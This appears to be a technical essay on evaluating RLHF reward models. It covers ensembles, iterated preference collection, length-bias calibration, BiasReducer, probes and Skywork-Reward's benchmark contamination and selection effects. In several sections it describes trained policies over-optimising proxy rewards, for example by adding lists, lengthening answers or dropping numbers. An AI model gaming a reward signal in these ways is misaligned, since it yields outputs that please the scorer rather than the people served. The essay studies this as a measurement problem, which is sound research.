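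When reward models fine-tuned from one base appear to share an error, part of it comes from that base, and a developer can average that part out by using models built on several bases. Eisenstein and colleagues compared ensembles of five reward models on the summarisation task, counting how often the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average. This rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and to 90% with one whose members differed in pretraining.

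The judge in that comparison was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so Eisenstein and colleagues worried that its errors might match those of the reward models it was judging. They repeated the test with PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen the preference data. Ensembles still beat single models. In reinforcement learning, however, PaLM 2's ratings showed more over-optimisation than the T5 judge's, with win rates falling as policies moved further from their starting point. Errors shared by the T5 judge and the reward models could explain this difference, but PaLM 2's ratings may also have reflected different preferences.

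The policies' outputs give more direct evidence of shared error. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a chatbot policy on the ensemble with varied pretraining, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about 50%, compared with about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the preference data. Three of the five members led to the same habit when used alone. Summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the original post. Policies trained to write factually accurate summaries learned to leave out numbers. A penalty for disagreement could not have stopped these habits, because the members' scores agreed in favoring them.

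The lists are especially revealing because annotators had shown no clear preference for them. The models seem to have generalized in the same wrong way to responses unlike those in their training data. Changing the pretraining seed didn't prevent this, perhaps because all five runs used the same architecture and drew on the same collection of text.

### New preferences in each round

If reward models go wrong on unfamiliar responses, a natural remedy is to collect preferences on the responses the policy now writes, which developers call iterated RLHF. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied it over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, the current policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the pairs, and the researchers trained a new proxy and then a new policy. The proxies had 70 or 160 million parameters.

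The experiment compared three training sets for each round's new proxy: the latest pairs only, all pairs so far, and a sample from all rounds no larger than one round's data. Using all pairs worked best. The other two performed similarly, with the sample slightly ahead, so the advantage of using all pairs probably came more from the amount of data than from its variety. All three did much better than a single round, after which policies that moved far from the starting model ended with negative gold scores.

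Wolf and colleagues also averaged the proxies from successive rounds. With 70 million parameters, the average was not significantly better than the latest proxy alone. With 160 million, it did nearly as well as pooling all the data. Improvements were small after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whichever method they used. Restarting each policy from the original model also mattered, because policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover.

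The gold model kept this evaluation independent of the proxies. A developer without one might use the fourth round's reward model to check the third round's policy. If each reward model trained on all the pairs collected so far, three-quarters of the fourth model's data also trained the third, so the two share many of the labels' chance errors. If each trained only on its own round's pairs, they share none of these errors. Training on all the pairs is therefore the worst method for a reward model that evaluates a policy, even though it is the best for one that guides it. Wolf and colleagues did not need to consider this conflict because they had a gold model.

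### What disagreement between guide and evaluator can show

Developers can also choose an evaluator that someone else trained on other data. In *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) did this to test a way of rescaling reward scores before using them to steer a language model's choice of words. When the reward model UltraRM-13B guided the text and another, Skywork-Llama, evaluated it, rescaling raised the average score by 0.31, from −0.97 to −0.66. When a third model, Skywork-Qwen, guided the text and UltraRM-13B evaluated it, the average rose by only 0.06.

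To explain the difference, Wang, Lin and colleagues measured how often the models disagreed. They generated ten responses to each of 300 prompts and compared the models' preferences on all 45 pairs per prompt. UltraRM-13B disagreed with Skywork-Llama on 31.0% of pairs and with Skywork-Qwen on 40.3%. They concluded that a greater mismatch in preferences led to the smaller improvement.

Two comparisons are too few to establish that, and they differ in other ways. They used different methods of steering text, and UltraRM-13B was the guide in one and the evaluator in the other. The improvements were also measured on two different evaluators' scales, so 0.31 isn't necessarily a larger improvement than 0.06.

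The conclusion is plausible anyway, because the covariance formula almost guarantees it. The improvement measured by an evaluator depends on how much its scores rise and fall with the guide's, and more disagreement generally means a lower covariance. But the formula works the same way whatever causes the disagreement. Two models could disagree on 31% of pairs because they learned the same preferences but each independently got 19% of pairs wrong ($2 \times 0.19 \times 0.81 \approx 0.31$), or because their annotators had different tastes, even if neither model made any errors.

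If the guide and the evaluator disagree because their errors are independent, the developer should trust the evaluator's lower figure, which is closer to the truth. If they disagree because tastes differ, the evaluator's figure describes the benefit to its own annotators and may understate the benefit to the people the guide was meant to represent. Low disagreement is also ambiguous, because two models could agree either because both are accurate or because they have the same faults, in which case both would show a large improvement.

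New human labels could help show whether the models disagree because their annotators have different tastes or because the models make errors. A developer could show people from both groups of annotators some pairs on which the models disagree. If each group mostly sided with its own model, the cause would be a difference in taste. If the groups mostly agreed with each other, and sided sometimes with one model and sometimes with the other, the cause would be error. The developer would also need labels for some pairs on which the models agree, to find errors the models share.

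### Training the guide and evaluator on separate halves

A common choice of evaluator is a larger model from the guide's family. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained policies with RM-Gemma-2B as the guide and compared them using both RM-Gemma-7B and GPT-4o-mini. Against one rival method, theirs won 48.7% of comparisons and lost 43.8% according to RM-Gemma-7B. GPT-4o-mini gave it a wider margin, 51.5% to 38.0%, so these results show no sign that using an evaluator from the guide's family favoured the new method. But both policies were trained with the same guide, so an error shared by the guide and the evaluator would raise both scores and largely cancel out. Such an error distorts the result more when a developer compares a trained policy with its starting point.

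A developer with a single dataset can make the evaluator more independent by dividing the data. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) split a dataset in half to test whether a strong reward model can learn from a weaker one. They trained a small "teacher" on the original labels in one half, had it relabel the other half, and trained a larger "student" on the new labels. The teacher therefore scored only examples it had not trained on. The same split would work for a guide and an evaluator if each trained on the original labels in its own half.

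Suppose that, of the 0.16 variance in the shared error in the earlier example, 0.06 comes from chance mistakes in the common labels and 0.10 from the annotators' tastes and the base model. If the guide and evaluator are trained on separate halves of the data, they no longer share the chance mistakes, so the evaluator measures an improvement of 1.10 instead of 1.16, while the true improvement is still 1.00. But the guide is less accurate because it has half as much data. The variance from chance mistakes roughly doubles to 0.12, which raises the guide's total error from 0.50 to 0.56.

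An unequal split would reduce the guide's error. If the guide trained on 80% of the pairs, its error would be only about 0.51. The remaining 20% would be enough for the evaluator as long as it still learned the preferences reasonably well, because its individual errors are unrelated to the guide's. They therefore tend to average out over many responses and don't favour the policy.

Eisenstein and colleagues recount that in 2022 Anthropic's researchers trained two reward models on separate splits of the preference data, one to guide the policy and one to evaluate it. Both models' scores rose, but the gap between them widened as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that even this gap understated the over-optimisation, because both reward models were built on base models pretrained on the same text.

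Le and colleagues give a rough idea of how much error can belong to a dataset as a whole. They tested each student on other datasets with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. The students trained in the simplest way fell an average of 6.4 percentage points short of the strong models that served as a ceiling. The teacher's imperfect labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those points. Even strong models trained on the original labels fell short by the other 5.2. The datasets differ in their prompts, writing styles, annotators and labelling rules, so we can't tell which of these was responsible. Two halves of one dataset share all of these, so an evaluator trained on the second half would miss much of this error.

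An evaluator built on a different base model and trained on different annotators' preferences would expose more of the reward model's errors, but a lower score could also reflect differences in what the two groups of annotators prefer.

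## Removing length bias with the same responses used for testing

An ensemble can't average out a preference that all its members share, and many reward models share a preference for long answers. If a shared error depends on something measurable, such as length, a developer can estimate it and subtract it from the scores. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does this for published reward models without retraining them or collecting new data. It estimates the length bias from the same benchmark responses it uses to measure accuracy. This reuse barely distorts the accuracy figures, because the correction ignores the preference labels. It does make the reported drop in the correlation between length and score less informative, because the method produces that drop automatically.

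### Splitting a score into quality and a length bonus

Huang and colleagues assume that a score is the sum of a calibrated reward and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(\ell(y)),$$

where $\ell(y)$ is the number of characters in response $y$. The score gap between two responses is then the calibrated gap plus $b(\ell(y_1)) - b(\ell(y_2))$, so the task is to estimate the difference in bias and subtract it.

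The method relies on three assumptions. The first, independence, is that the calibrated gap averages zero among pairs with any two given lengths, so neither the longer nor the shorter response tends to be better. The second is that there are enough responses of similar length to average over, and the third is that the bias changes slowly with length.

The most important assumption is that a response's real quality is independent of its length. If this holds, the average score at each length equals the length bias plus a constant, which cancels when two responses are compared. If long responses really are better or worse, the average also includes some of that difference in quality, and subtracting the average removes that difference from the scores.

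*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a critic, a model that scored responses as correct or incorrect, for which independence fails. Long responses were less often correct, so their lower scores were partly justified. But among responses to the same problem with the same outcome, score and length still had a correlation of −0.43, and this remaining correlation was bias. Removing it lowered the chance that a random correct response outscored a random incorrect one from 0.959 to 0.941. Separating this bias from the justified effect required knowing which responses were correct. Huang and colleagues' method doesn't use that information, which keeps label noise out of the correction but leaves no way to separate the two effects.

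### Fitting the curve

The simplest estimate of the bias at a given length is the average score of all responses within a fixed distance of that length. A short distance leaves few responses to average, while a long one blurs real changes in the bias. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer locally weighted regression, which fits a separate straight line around each response:

1. For response $i$, take the fraction $f$ of all responses that are closest to it in length. This fraction is the bandwidth.
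2. Give each of these responses the weight $\big(1-(d_{ij}/d_i)^3\big)^3$, where $d_{ij}$ is its difference in length from response $i$ and $d_i$ is the largest such difference in the window. The weight falls from 1 at the same length to 0 at the edge.
3. Fit a weighted straight line that predicts score from length, and read off its value at response $i$'s own length.
4. After doing this for every response, reduce the weight of responses whose scores are far from the curve, and refit. Huang and colleagues repeat this three times, so that a few extreme scores can't distort the result.
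5. Subtract the fitted value from each response's score.

For example, suppose the curve is at 2.0 for responses of 1,500 characters and at 1.2 for responses of 500. Before the subtraction, a long response with a score of 2.3 ranks above a short one with 1.9. Afterward, the long response has 0.3 and the short one has 0.7, so the short one ranks higher.

### Accuracy on RewardBench

RewardBench is a public benchmark of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. Its overall score averages a reward model's accuracy over four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. For each of 33 reward models, Huang and colleagues fitted the curve to all 5,970 responses and then measured accuracy on the same pairs. They compared this correction with a common length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 points per character.

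| Correction | Average change in score | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | +2.18 | +5.97 | −1.76 |
| Local average | +2.29 | +8.34 | −2.73 |
| Local regression | +2.93 | +9.01 | −1.03 |
| Length penalty, then local regression | +3.11 | +9.22 | −1.02 |

The abstract reports a gain of 3.11 points without naming the variant, which is the combination of penalty and regression. A separate test of different bandwidths reproduces both this figure and the 2.93 points for regression alone. The penalty alone achieved most of the gain, 2.75 points, when Huang and colleagues first put all the reward models' scores on a common scale. This was only 0.18 less than regression alone.

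### Why reuse hardly affects accuracy

The regression uses lengths and scores but no preference labels, so reversing an annotator's label would not change the curve or the calibrated scores. The covariance between each label and its prediction is therefore zero, and by Efron's formula so is the optimism. With random labels, for example, accuracy would average 50% both before and after the correction.

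Efron's formula doesn't cover new responses, for which a small difference could remain because each response helps determine the curve at its own length. On RewardBench the bandwidth was 0.9, so each window contained about 5,370 responses. If their lengths were evenly spread, their weights would total about 3,100, and a typical response would supply about one three-thousandth of its own fitted value. Leaving out a response that scored 3 points above the curve would change its calibrated score by about 0.001. The longest responses have more influence because they have fewer neighbours. The curve is about as flexible as one with three parameters, so it meets the stability condition for skipping cross-fitting.

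Huang and colleagues also tried much smaller calibration sets, averaging over ten random samples of each size. The regression improved plain accuracy by 1.3 points with 1% of the benchmark (about 30 pairs) and by 2.4 points with 5% (about 150 pairs). Larger samples, up to half the benchmark, did no better. They don't specify whether they measured accuracy on the sampled pairs or the whole benchmark, but the result is reassuring either way. If they used the whole benchmark, 95% of the test pairs were not used in the 150-pair fit. If they used only the sampled pairs, each response had about 20 times its usual influence on the curve, yet the gain was no larger than with bigger samples. A developer could therefore fit the curve on a few hundred responses and test it on the rest with almost no loss of improvement.

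Choosing the settings by benchmark accuracy would make the correction depend on the test labels. Huang and colleagues used a bandwidth of 0.9 on RewardBench because they worried that some lengths had too few responses for a narrower window. Of the ten bandwidths they tested, 0.9 was also the best for the combined method, whose gains ranged from 2.84 to 3.11 points and averaged 2.98. Picking the best of the ten would therefore have added only about 0.13 points over the average. They also tried multiplying the subtracted bias by a constant, and the regression's largest gain, 3.14 points, came with a constant of 1.4. They kept the constant at 1 for their main results, so this search didn't improve those results.

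### A benchmark that favours short answers

The benchmark's content is a bigger problem than the reuse of its responses. Huang and colleagues report that always picking the shorter response scores 60% on RewardBench and 90% on its Chat Hard category. Length and quality are therefore not independent on this benchmark, and any correction that favours short responses has an advantage.

Suppose that, without length bias, a reward model's score gap in favour of the correct response would average 1, with a standard deviation of 1, but the model adds 0.5 to the score of the longer response. The table shows the effect of removing exactly that bonus.

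| Share of pairs in which the correct response is shorter | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.9% | 84.1% | −6.8 |
| 40% | 83.6% | 84.1% | +0.5 |
| 50% | 81.2% | 84.1% | +2.9 |
| 60% | 78.8% | 84.1% | +5.3 |
| 90% | 71.6% | 84.1% | +12.6 |

In the example, the correction gains 2.9 points on a balanced benchmark because it removes a length bonus that is unrelated to quality and causes mistakes. If the correct response is shorter in 60% of pairs, the gain is 5.3 points, and nearly half of it comes from the benchmark's imbalance. We can't tell from this how much of the real 2.93-point gain comes from imbalance. But the best constant was 1.4, so accuracy kept rising after the correction had removed the overall length trend. Huang and colleagues also conclude that the ideal correlation between length and score on RewardBench is slightly negative.

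*Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports a similar effect in training. Its method reduces bias by changing how much weight each training pair gets, and the paper also tests weights based on length alone as a rough, untuned comparison. The length-only weights improved accuracy on the Hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, in which the correct response has the plainer style, but they reduced accuracy on the Easy part and on preference data from other sources far more than the full method did.

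Holding out data doesn't help, because new pairs built the same way as RewardBench would show the same inflated gain. A developer could instead report accuracy separately for pairs where the correct response is shorter and pairs where it is longer, and weight the two figures equally. Huang and colleagues' finding that calibration beat most two-model ensembles needs the same check, since that comparison also used RewardBench.

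### A correlation that falls by construction

Averaged over the 33 reward models, the absolute correlation between length and score on RewardBench fell from 0.293 to 0.023 after the regression. Huang and colleagues present this as evidence that the method removes the models' preference for length, but they measured the correlation on the same responses they used to fit the curve. With an ordinary straight-line regression, the scores left after subtracting the line have exactly zero correlation with length on those responses, whatever the original scores were. With a flexible curve and a rank correlation, the correlation is only approximately zero. The method would push the correlation close to zero even if a reward model scored every response perfectly and longer responses really were better.

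The drop would largely persist on new responses from the same source, because the curve is so stable. When Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) fitted and tested the same method on separate data in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the correlation still fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Testing on the same responses therefore inflates the drop very little, but the drop shows only that the subtraction worked as arithmetic.

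Lamparth and colleagues then measured the correlation among responses to the same prompt. It rose after calibration, from 0.103 to 0.116 in one test and from 0.076 to 0.096 in another. This can happen when the overall trend is steeper than the trend within each prompt. Suppose scores rise by 0.1 points per 1,000 characters among responses to the same prompt, but by 0.3 points overall because some prompts call for long answers and also tend to receive high scores. Subtracting the overall trend leaves −0.2 within each prompt, a bias twice as strong in the opposite direction. The correlation within prompts is the one that affects a policy, because best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning both depend on differences between responses to the same prompt.

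Lamparth and colleagues argue that this weakness is general, and that any check on the feature a correction targets "passes by construction". They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test responses can show whether a correction removed a bias or moved it to another feature, even if the researcher knows the true reward. In one of their experiments, adding a length penalty during reinforcement learning shortened a policy's answers as intended, but the policy also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly. To detect such a shift, a developer has to examine what the trained policy writes and measure other features as well as length.

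### Model rankings and trained policies

Huang and colleagues also tested the method on tasks outside RewardBench. They had eight reward models rank 184 language models by their answers to AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, and fitted each curve to the roughly 150,000 answers being ranked. They compared the rankings with several versions of Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers.

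Averaged over the eight reward models, the rank correlation with the Arena's February ranking rose from 0.85 to 0.95. With the August ranking, which included more models, the average rose only from 0.89 to 0.90, and the correlation fell for two of the eight reward models. With a length-adjusted version of the August ranking, the average rose from 0.85 to 0.92. None of these results is circular, because the votes had no influence on the curves. The two August gains differ so much because the adjusted ranking also had a length effect removed. Comparison with that ranking therefore favours any method that removes length effects, whether or not voters had good reasons to prefer longer answers.

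The other test used calibrated scores to train policies with direct preference optimisation (DPO). For each of about 60,000 prompts, the researchers scored five responses from the policy, applied the correction, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They then measured the trained policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, which estimates how often GPT-4 would prefer the policy's answers to a baseline model's if length made no difference. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B with the reward model FsfairX.

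| Scores used for DPO | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length in characters | Average over eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 23.91% | 1,967 | 62.69 |
| Original | 41.82% | 2,404 | 60.45 |
| Length penalty | 49.98% | 1,989 | 61.75 |
| Local regression | 51.37% | 1,867 | 61.94 |

The regression raised the win rate by 9.55 points over the original scores. The other three combinations of policy and reward model gained between 6.8 and 9.5 points. The test used new answers to new prompts, and GPT-4's judgments played no part in the fit, so these gains are much better evidence than the fall in correlation. The experiment also tested the policy's own outputs, though Huang and colleagues didn't measure confidence or flattery. The simple penalty accounts for 8.16 of the 9.55 points, so the experiment supports correcting for length in some way more strongly than it supports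 fitting a curve.

### BiasReducer

More recent methods use separate data to learn a correction and to test it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BIASREDUCER*, introduced a method of that name which edits only a reward model's final layer, the weights $w$ that turn the internal representation $h$ of a response into the score $w^\top h$. BiasReducer learns to detect seven attributes, including length, confidence and flattery, and finds the direction $C$ in which the representation tends to change as an attribute increases. It then replaces $w$ with

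$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

At $\lambda = 1$, the edited score has zero covariance with the detected attribute on the data used to find $C$, again by construction. Liu, Miao and colleagues therefore judged their edits by accuracy on other data.

They started with 77,004 public preference pairs and removed any that shared a prompt or 13 consecutive words with the test benchmarks. They used 53,678 of the remaining pairs to find the directions and the other 13,172 to choose $\lambda$ for each attribute. They chose the $\lambda$ that changed the scores most without lowering accuracy on those 13,172 pairs by more than two percentage points. Removing the overlap keeps the benchmarks separate from the pairs used to make the edits, but it doesn't show whether the reward models had already trained on these public pairs. If they had memorised some of them, an edit would appear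 to do less damage than it does.

For each new dataset, BiasReducer still uses the test responses and their scores to select up to four edits. It doesn't use the labels, so label noise can't leak in through this step, as with the length curve. The selection needs little data. On one benchmark, 200 pairs per subset led to the same first choice as the full set 97% of the time, so a developer could easily use separate responses for this step.

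Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on RM-Bench's Hard setting and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. The largest gain was on Arena-StyleConflict, from 32.8% to 50.8%. Liu, Miao and colleagues built that test from 1,000 pairs in which one response was at least 1.3 times as long as the other and had at least as much formatting, but people preferred the shorter one. Always picking the shorter response would therefore score 100%. Random scores would average 50%, so an edit that reduced the reward models to random scoring would have raised average accuracy on this test by about 17 points.

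The two-point limit on lost accuracy is evidence against such damage, and so are the results from the policies that Liu, Miao and colleagues trained. When they replaced the original reward model with the edited one, the share of answers that Claude Sonnet 5 judged unnecessarily verbose fell from 74% to 58% for one policy and from 70% to 55% for another. Claude's quality ratings, on a ten-point scale, rose from 4.29 to 4.53 for the first policy and barely changed for the second.

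BiasReducer's settings affect its results much more than the bandwidth affects Huang and colleagues' results. Halving the number of detector coordinates that can be active at once cut the Arena-StyleConflict gain from 18.0 to 7.4 points, and increasing that number by half cut the gain to 10.6. If the default was chosen by its benchmark results, that choice could account for a substantial part of the reported improvement, even though the directions and edit strengths came from other data.

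### Probes built from synthetic answers

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided the independence assumption by making their own data. They had a language model write correct solutions to school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, then write a longer version of each. They averaged the difference between a reward model's representations of the long and short versions to get a direction, called a probe, and removed it from the representation of every response. Both versions are correct, so the probe should contain little information about correctness.

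In tests on these problems, the four newer reward models favored shorter answers, the opposite of the usual bias. One from the Allen Institute for AI preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct answer was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. Removing the probe raised the rate for verbose correct answers to 75.5% and left the rate for concise ones almost unchanged. On a benchmark in which correct answers tend to be short, the same bias would have improved the model's accuracy.

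Fein and colleagues then applied the maths probes to RewardBench 2, which contains many other kinds of prompt. For an older model that favoured long answers, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.611 to 0.067. It rose from 0.267 to 0.305 for a newer model that had penalised long answers on the maths problems. The method did not guarantee either change, because the probes came from different data. Average accuracy over the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

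They also compared probes with Huang and colleagues' calibration in best-of-N sampling. They built new probes from 293 AlpacaEval-style prompts and tested them on 512 others, with 64 responses to each. The average absolute correlation between length and score within each prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04, and the length-controlled win rate improved for four of the five reward models. The probes did better than the calibration on both measures. On held-out maths problems, the correlation within each prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, but the accuracy of the selected answers rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

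## Skywork-Reward and selection against a public benchmark

The length correction barely distorted accuracy on RewardBench because fitting it required no preference labels. A developer who uses RewardBench scores to choose training data, a loss function or a final model does use the labels, because the scores depend on them. The Skywork-Reward models, which led RewardBench in 2024 and seven benchmarks in 2025, are a well-documented example. Researchers first found that the models' training data included some of RewardBench's prompts. One researcher later suspected that a newer model in the series had overfitted another benchmark.

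### How benchmark prompts reached the training data

In September 2024, Skywork AI released two reward models and the roughly 80,000 preference pairs used to train them. Liu and colleagues had selected the pairs from about 378,000 in public datasets. The 27-billion-parameter model took first place on RewardBench with a score of 93.8, and the 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.5.

About a third of the pairs came from Magpie Ultra, a dataset whose prompts were written by Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The model was given an empty chat template and filled in what a user might type. Nathan Lambert, in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, searched Skywork's prompts for runs of seven or more words that also appear in RewardBench prompts, and found matches for 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 prompts. Lambert thought Meta had probably trained Llama on some of these prompts, since RewardBench includes prompts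 from popular training sets such as Alpaca. Llama would then have reproduced them when given the empty template. The benchmark's leaderboard now flags models known to have been trained on the data.

Liu and colleagues ran Lambert's script on their own dataset and on two others that many developers use. They also made a cleaned version, v0.2, by removing the matching pairs that came from Magpie Ultra.

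| Training dataset | RewardBench prompts with a match | Share of RewardBench | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 27% | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 13% | 2,394 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.1 | 673 | 23% | 5,402 |
| Skywork 80K, v0.2 | 460 | 15% | 445 |

The cleaning removed 92% of the matching training prompts, but more than two-thirds of the affected benchmark prompts still had a match. Some of these matches are probably harmless, because a run of seven matching words can be a stock opening. In Lambert's breakdown, 530 of the 673 matches were maths or coding problems. The coding matches were spread almost evenly over six programming languages, about 50 in each, so they may be the same 50 or so problems repeated in each language.

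### Why the scores rose after cleaning

Liu and colleagues retrained both models on the cleaned data, and the average scores went up. If the overlap had inflated the original scores, the retrained models should have scored lower.

| Model | Average | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, v0.1 | 92.5 | 95.8 | 87.3 | 90.6 | 96.2 |
| 8B, v0.2 | 93.1 | 94.7 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 96.7 |
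| 27B, v0.1 | 93.8 | 95.8 | 91.4 | 92.0 | 96.1 |
| 27B, v0.2 | 94.3 | 96.1 | 89.9 | 93.0 | 98.1 |

Shared prompts don't necessarily raise accuracy, because a preference label compares two particular responses. For a Magpie prompt, the training pair contained two answers by Llama, with the better one labeled by an older reward model, ArmoRM. RewardBench pairs the same prompt with different answers. If the prompt asks for a short story, a label ranking Llama's two stories is little help in ranking two others. By Efron's formula, optimism arises when a model's prediction follows the test pair's own label, and a matching prompt alone doesn't put that label in the training data.

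Having seen a prompt in training can help a reward model when the prompt has one right answer. If the preferred solution to a maths problem ended in 42, the model might learn that 42 is correct and recognise it in a solution it has never seen. Most of the matches were such problems, so removing them should have hurt the Reasoning score most, but that score rose in both models. Liu and colleagues had also trained the same two base models on Preference 700K, which overlaps with more of the benchmark, and those models scored only 86.9 and 88.1.

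Liu and colleagues suggest that many of the removed pairs had preference labels that conflicted with RewardBench's. They found nothing unusual about the prompts and left closer study of the responses to future work. Their explanation is plausible because the labels came from ArmoRM, which scores only 76.8 on Chat Hard. But the problem may be Magpie Ultra as a whole, not the overlap. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models on dozens of public datasets. The one trained on Magpie Ultra scored 68.1 on RewardBench, while those trained on three other Magpie datasets scored between 87 and 88. Removing 5,000 Magpie Ultra pairs that don't match the benchmark would help distinguish the two explanations, but the team doesn't report trying it.

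The team mentions using a validation set to decide when to stop training, but only for the retrained models, so the data may not have been the only change. v0.2 still overlapped with 15% of the benchmark, although removing every matching pair gave almost identical scores.

### The luck of the best version

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of pairs. For a model that is right 93% of the time, the standard error on 2,985 pairs is

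$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{2985}} \approx 0.0047,$$

or 0.47 percentage points. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a true accuracy of 93%, and their errors are unrelated. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score about 93.9%. It will appear 0.9 points better than it is.

RewardBench's scoring makes this somewhat worse, because its four categories count equally but differ in size: 358 pairs in Chat, 456 in Chat Hard, 740 in Safety and 1,431 in Reasoning. One Chat pair therefore counts about four times as much as one Reasoning pair. For a model with 93% accuracy in every category, the standard error is

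$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{0.93 \times 0.07\left(\frac{1}{358}+\frac{1}{456}+\frac{1}{740}+\frac{1}{1431}\right)} \approx 0.0054,$$

which raises the winner's expected advantage to 1.0 point. This ignores the weighting of subsets within each category, which would change the figure slightly.

Real versions of a model mostly fail on the same pairs, which has the opposite effect. If all 20 versions get a pair wrong, it lowers every score equally and doesn't affect which version wins. When the versions' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. With $\rho = 0.8$, two versions would disagree on only about 2.6% of pairs, and the best of 20 would look 0.4 or 0.5 points better than it is.

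Liu and colleagues trained the 27B model with eight loss functions and compared the results on RewardBench. The standard Bradley–Terry loss scored highest at 93.8, and the next four scored 93.7, 93.6, 93.4 and 93.3. These five scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, less than half what independent errors would produce even if the models were equally good, so a correlation of about 0.8 between their errors is realistic. Picking the five closest scores slightly exaggerates the similarity. Because Bradley–Terry was the default choice anyway, the search probably did little to inflate the published score. The comparison is also weak evidence that Bradley–Terry is better than the next-best losses, since a lead of 0.1 points could easily be chance.

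The average scores rose by 0.6 and 0.5 points after cleaning, which could also be due to chance. The standard error of the difference between two versions is about 0.3 points if their errors have a correlation of 0.8, and about 0.8 points if their errors are uncorrelated. The 27B model's 2-point gain in Reasoning is harder to attribute to sampling, but it is one of the two largest of the eight category changes in the table.

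The overlap probably didn't inflate the original scores much, and removing it didn't consistently improve results on other benchmarks. In later tests by Liu and colleagues, the cleaned 27B model scored an average of 0.7 points higher than the original across seven benchmarks, but the cleaned 8B model scored an average of 1.0 point lower and dropped 7.1 points on RM-Bench.

### Choosing data that suits the benchmark

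After the release, Liu and colleagues inspected their data by hand and filtered it again with several language models. Trained on the remaining 66,000 pairs, the 27B model scored 96.3 and the 8B model scored 94.9. Adding 20,000 pairs they had discarded earlier raised these scores to 96.8 and 95.5. They held the new models back for more testing because it was unclear whether the scores reflected "overfitting or genuinely improved reward signals in RLHF".

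Picking the version that scored highest by chance can't explain a rise from 93.8 to 96.8. The standard error is 0.54, so the rise is between five and six standard errors, and a developer choosing among equally good, independent versions would need tens of millions of them to expect such a score. Building each version on the last winner may accumulate chance gains faster, but three points would still be a lot to gain by luck.

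The filtering could instead have made the training data more like RewardBench. The remaining pairs might favor the same kinds of answers as the benchmark and share its patterns, such as the shorter response being correct in 60% of pairs. As with the length correction, testing on new pairs of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, but the gain might be much smaller or absent on the responses a policy writes during training.

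QRM-Gemma-2-27B, a derivative of Skywork's larger model, illustrates the risk. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, it scored slightly higher than the original on RewardBench (94.4 against 93.8). But it scored lower on RMB, a benchmark of 49 kinds of real-world task (53.4 against 69.5), and on PPE Preference, which uses people's votes from Chatbot Arena (52.3 against 60.3). Selection by leaderboard had also left developers with many similar models. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of RewardBench's top 20 models used the same base model or very similar training data.

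### Evidence from machine-learning competitions

Statisticians have long warned that repeated use of one test set makes its results unreliable. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) looked for this problem in more than 100 competitions on Kaggle, where teams compete to build the best predictive model. Teams could check their scores on one test set throughout a competition, and a second set, used only once, decided the final ranking. If teams had fitted their models to the noise in the first set, their scores should have dropped on the second. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

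Large test sets and mistakes shared between models probably help explain this, because both limit how much luck can raise the best version's score. The finding is reassuring about luck in choosing a reward model, but it has two limits here. Kaggle keeps its test labels secret, whereas anyone can download RewardBench's prompts, responses and labels. A competition's two test sets also usually come from the same source, so comparing scores on them can't reveal whether a model does well on that source but badly on other data.

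### Skywork-Reward-V2

In July 2025, the Skywork team (Liu and colleagues) released eight new reward models. They had gathered 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. People checked a small part of the data, language models labelled more by following those examples, and two reward models helped to filter the rest. The strongest model, an 8-billion-parameter model known as the 40M version, also trained on discarded pairs whose labels the team had flipped. It beat every other open reward model on all seven benchmarks in the paper, scoring 97.8 on RewardBench and 96.0 on RM-Bench. The best earlier open reward model in the comparison scored 75.4 on RM-Bench.

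Liu and colleagues selected first-stage checkpoints by accuracy on their own human-verified pairs, and they don't report choosing pairs or models by benchmark scores. But they plotted the average of six public benchmarks at each round of the work. They also advise others to stop adding data once gains on such benchmarks become small, and a developer who does this is selecting on the benchmarks.

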